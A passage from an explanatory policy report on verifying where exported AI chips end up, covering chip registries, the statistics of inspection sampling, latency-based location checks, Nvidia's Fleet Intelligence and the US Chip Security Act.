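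| Resale or move | New owner or address | Nobody reports it |
| Retirement | Proof that the chip was destroyed | The owner reports a working chip as scrap |

Chip retirements are easy to overlook. If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre failed each year, the owner could write off 5,000 chips a year without arousing suspicion. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips, or at least read their serial numbers, before removing them from the registry.

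An accurate registry would avoid much of the guesswork in customs data, because a chip that crossed three borders would still have only one entry, which would list its model. Unusual owners would also stand out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An official who saw that many chips registered to a drug company could ask to inspect them.

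BIS has no chip registry. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the agency had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. The monthly reports under its November 2026 rule are the closest thing to an official registry, but they don't require serial numbers and cover only recipients with American parent companies.

### How many chips would inspectors need to see?

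Inspectors could check a registry by sampling it. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* randomly chosen chips are all present with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was 37% below the company's recorded imports. If 37% of the chips on a list really were missing, ten random checks would find at least one missing chip 99% of the time. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. When the missing share is small, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by that share, so if one chip in a thousand were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

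A larger sample could also measure smuggling. Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 450,000 smuggled chips. If they were all Nvidia's, they would be about 4.5% of the roughly 10 million AI chips the company had shipped by the end of 2025. If inspectors picked 2,000 of those chips at random and couldn't find 90 of them, the 90% range for the total number missing would be about 370,000 to 530,000. The top of that range is less than 1.5 times the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power. Some of the missing chips would be in storage or lawfully resold, so inspectors would have to trace the 90 before calling them smuggled.

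The formula assumes that inspectors can see any chip they choose. An owner who can refuse a visit, or who has a week's notice, can hide a shortage by moving chips between sites. Inspectors should count a refusal as a missing chip, because leaving it out makes the sample look more complete than the fleet is. They also have to choose chips from across the whole list, because if they check 300 chips in one well-run building, they learn only about that building.

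The serial numbers have to be genuine too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the company's own inspectors about what was on the site. If 37% of a company's chips are gone but it has replaced nine-tenths of them with convincing fakes that carry copied labels, only 3.7% look missing, and ten checks find a gap only 31% of the time. Inspectors can check a working chip's electronic identity, which is much harder to copy than a label.

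Finally, the registry has to be complete, since inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on it. A registry of Nvidia's exports would leave out Huawei's chips, including those with dies that TSMC made for a front company.

### Timing a chip's replies

Visits are slow and expensive, so several groups have proposed checking locations over a network. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the available methods. According to CSET's *Export Controls* page, they found that network checks and physical inspections were the two best methods and that network checks were more cost-effective. They recommend using mostly network checks, with a small number of inspections. Tavenner (2026) discusses the report with one of them in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

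In a network check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the network equipment and the chip add delays.

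A fast reply to a location check is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

For export controls, officials often need to know only that a chip is outside China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that timing a chip's replies to a server is much less precise than GPS, but precise enough for this and harder to fake. The precision needed depends on the country. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, should reply much faster.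 Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. That leaves very little time for network delays or for the chip to sign its answer.

Radio and laser links through air carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would use a stricter limit, about 13 milliseconds for Singapore instead of 19.

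Ordinary internet connections can be too slow to set a useful limit on how far away a chip could be. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured reply times from British Columbia to two large cloud companies in September 2024. For one, Microsoft's Azure, the calculated distance reached across the Pacific. The post seems to multiply the full round-trip time by the speed of light, which doubles the distance, but even half that distance would be a very loose limit. Landmark servers therefore need to be close to the data centres and well connected to them.

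A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer location checks for a chip in China. If the computer had the chip's key, it could answer immediately. Otherwise it would have to forward each check to China, and the delay would expose the deception. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who has the chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a national system would have to tell apart millions of chips as they age.

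Neighbouring machines could also check on one another. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm they are still together, so a thief would have to move the whole "neighborhood". This would reveal the theft of a few installed servers, but not the diversion of an entire order before installation.

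Network checks also depend on the chip being switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that doesn't reply could be broken, boxed up, running in a secure data centre with no internet connection, or diverted to Shenzhen.

With a registry, inspectors know which chips should reply to a location check. If it lists 10,000 chips at a site and 9,500 reply quickly, inspectors have to look for only the other 500. IAPS suggests starting with network checks and using video or site visits when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and AI can now generate a convincing feed.

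### Trackers and Nvidia's software

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly placed physical trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion. In one 2024 case, agents reportedly put large trackers on the boxes of a shipment of Dell servers and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

A tracker can show that a particular box went from one country to another, which trade records don't. But smugglers know to look for trackers, and one that is removed with the packaging can't show where the server goes next. The results would also be a poor basis for estimating total smuggling, because agents choose shipments they already suspect. Half of the tracked shipments could go to China even if a much smaller share of all exports did.

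Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works on chips that are already installed. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program on its servers that reads operating data and sends it to an Nvidia-run service. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, while the tool was in development, an Nvidia official said it could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The tool was optional then, but Nvidia is now making it compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the US.

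The tool works with Hopper chips, but according to TecnoAndroid, it can cryptographically confirm the identity of only Blackwell and later chips. The hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says others have demonstrated location checks based on reply times with Hopper H100s. Nvidia has sold millions of Hoppers outside China, so excluding them from the identity check leaves a large gap.

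According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia also has the same conflict of interest as Supermicro's inspectors, because it would be checking its own customers. BIS could reduce this problem by running some of the landmark servers itself and comparing Nvidia's results with its own.

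A smuggler would not install the program, so the customers who do are probably not the main concern. Nvidia would notice only if it knew which chips should be reporting, and its sales records often don't show that.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. As introduced in May 2025, the bill also authorised the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip product's location and current end user, which would in effect have been an official registry.

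The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that version also required chipmakers to report credible information about diversion. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to put the main requirements in place, according to Legis1, a legislation-tracking site.

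Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a bill in Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December, according to Eastland, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass the act, as it has every year for half a century.

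The answer depends largely on which mechanism the department accepts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, lists facility inspections, location signals from the chips, and attestations, which are companies' formal statements about where their chips are. A company that has diverted chips would presumably sign a false attestation, so a system that relied on attestations would add little to the export declarations officials already have.

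The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe. It also weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible, but not the claim that they are untested on a large scale.

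### Costs, security and lost sales

IAPS estimates that a system based on reply times would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of four H100 servers. That presumably excludes the staff who would visit chips that didn't reply. Sellers and customers would also have more paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a Nvidia server seller in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules already put honest, fully screened customers through another layer of compliance. He was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

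The most serious objection is that building location checks into chips could make the systems that use those chips less secure, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location software would use identity features the chips already have.

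The reply is convincing for a simple check, in which the chip only signs a random number, but it gets weaker as the software can do more. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before going online. An attacker who broke into that licensing system might be able to disable a whole data centre, a risk that a system measuring only reply times doesn't have.

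The privacy objection also depends on the design. The CAIS Action Fund says location software could not read what a chip is computing or monitor its workload. That is true of a check that only has the chip return a signed number, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how the chips are performing. A cloud company might reasonably object to its supplier knowing how busy its machines are, and Nvidia doesn't need that information to locate them.

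Some industry groups fear that location checks will drive foreign customers to other suppliers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that companies backing the bill reject this concern in an open letter. The CAIS Action Fund argues that checks would increase sales, because the government could approve exports that it would otherwise block. For now, buyers have few alternatives of similar quality. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese customers want most of it. The concern about losing customers could become stronger if Chinese production grows quickly.

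Chips already sold are harder to track. They could run location software, but their owners would have to install it, and anyone holding smuggled chips would refuse. A registry could add old chips from sales records, though many have changed hands since. The problem should shrink with time. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3 times a year, chips in use today will make up only about 9% of the total in two years, or 16% if it grows 2.5 times a year. But old chips keep working, and a new registry would not show how many were smuggled into China before it began.

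### Every chip in its place

Even if a chip registry, location checks and inspections all worked, the AI chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor would pass. They would be on the registry, reply to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, and be in the right rack when an inspector arrived.

A registry could record the end user, but it would rely on the data centre to supply the name. In the case of the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia, the registry might have shown only the local company that their employer had registered there.

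Even the customer's correct name would not show whether it was training a large model or recommending videos. To check this, Shavit also proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on, and that developers keep an account of each large training run. Inspectors could then compare the two and repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the account was true. This would show how the chips were used, which a list of serial numbers can't, but a developer would have to let inspectors, or machines that both sides trusted, examine its most valuable secrets. Fleet Intelligence and the location checks in the Chip Security Act do not include this kind of inspection.
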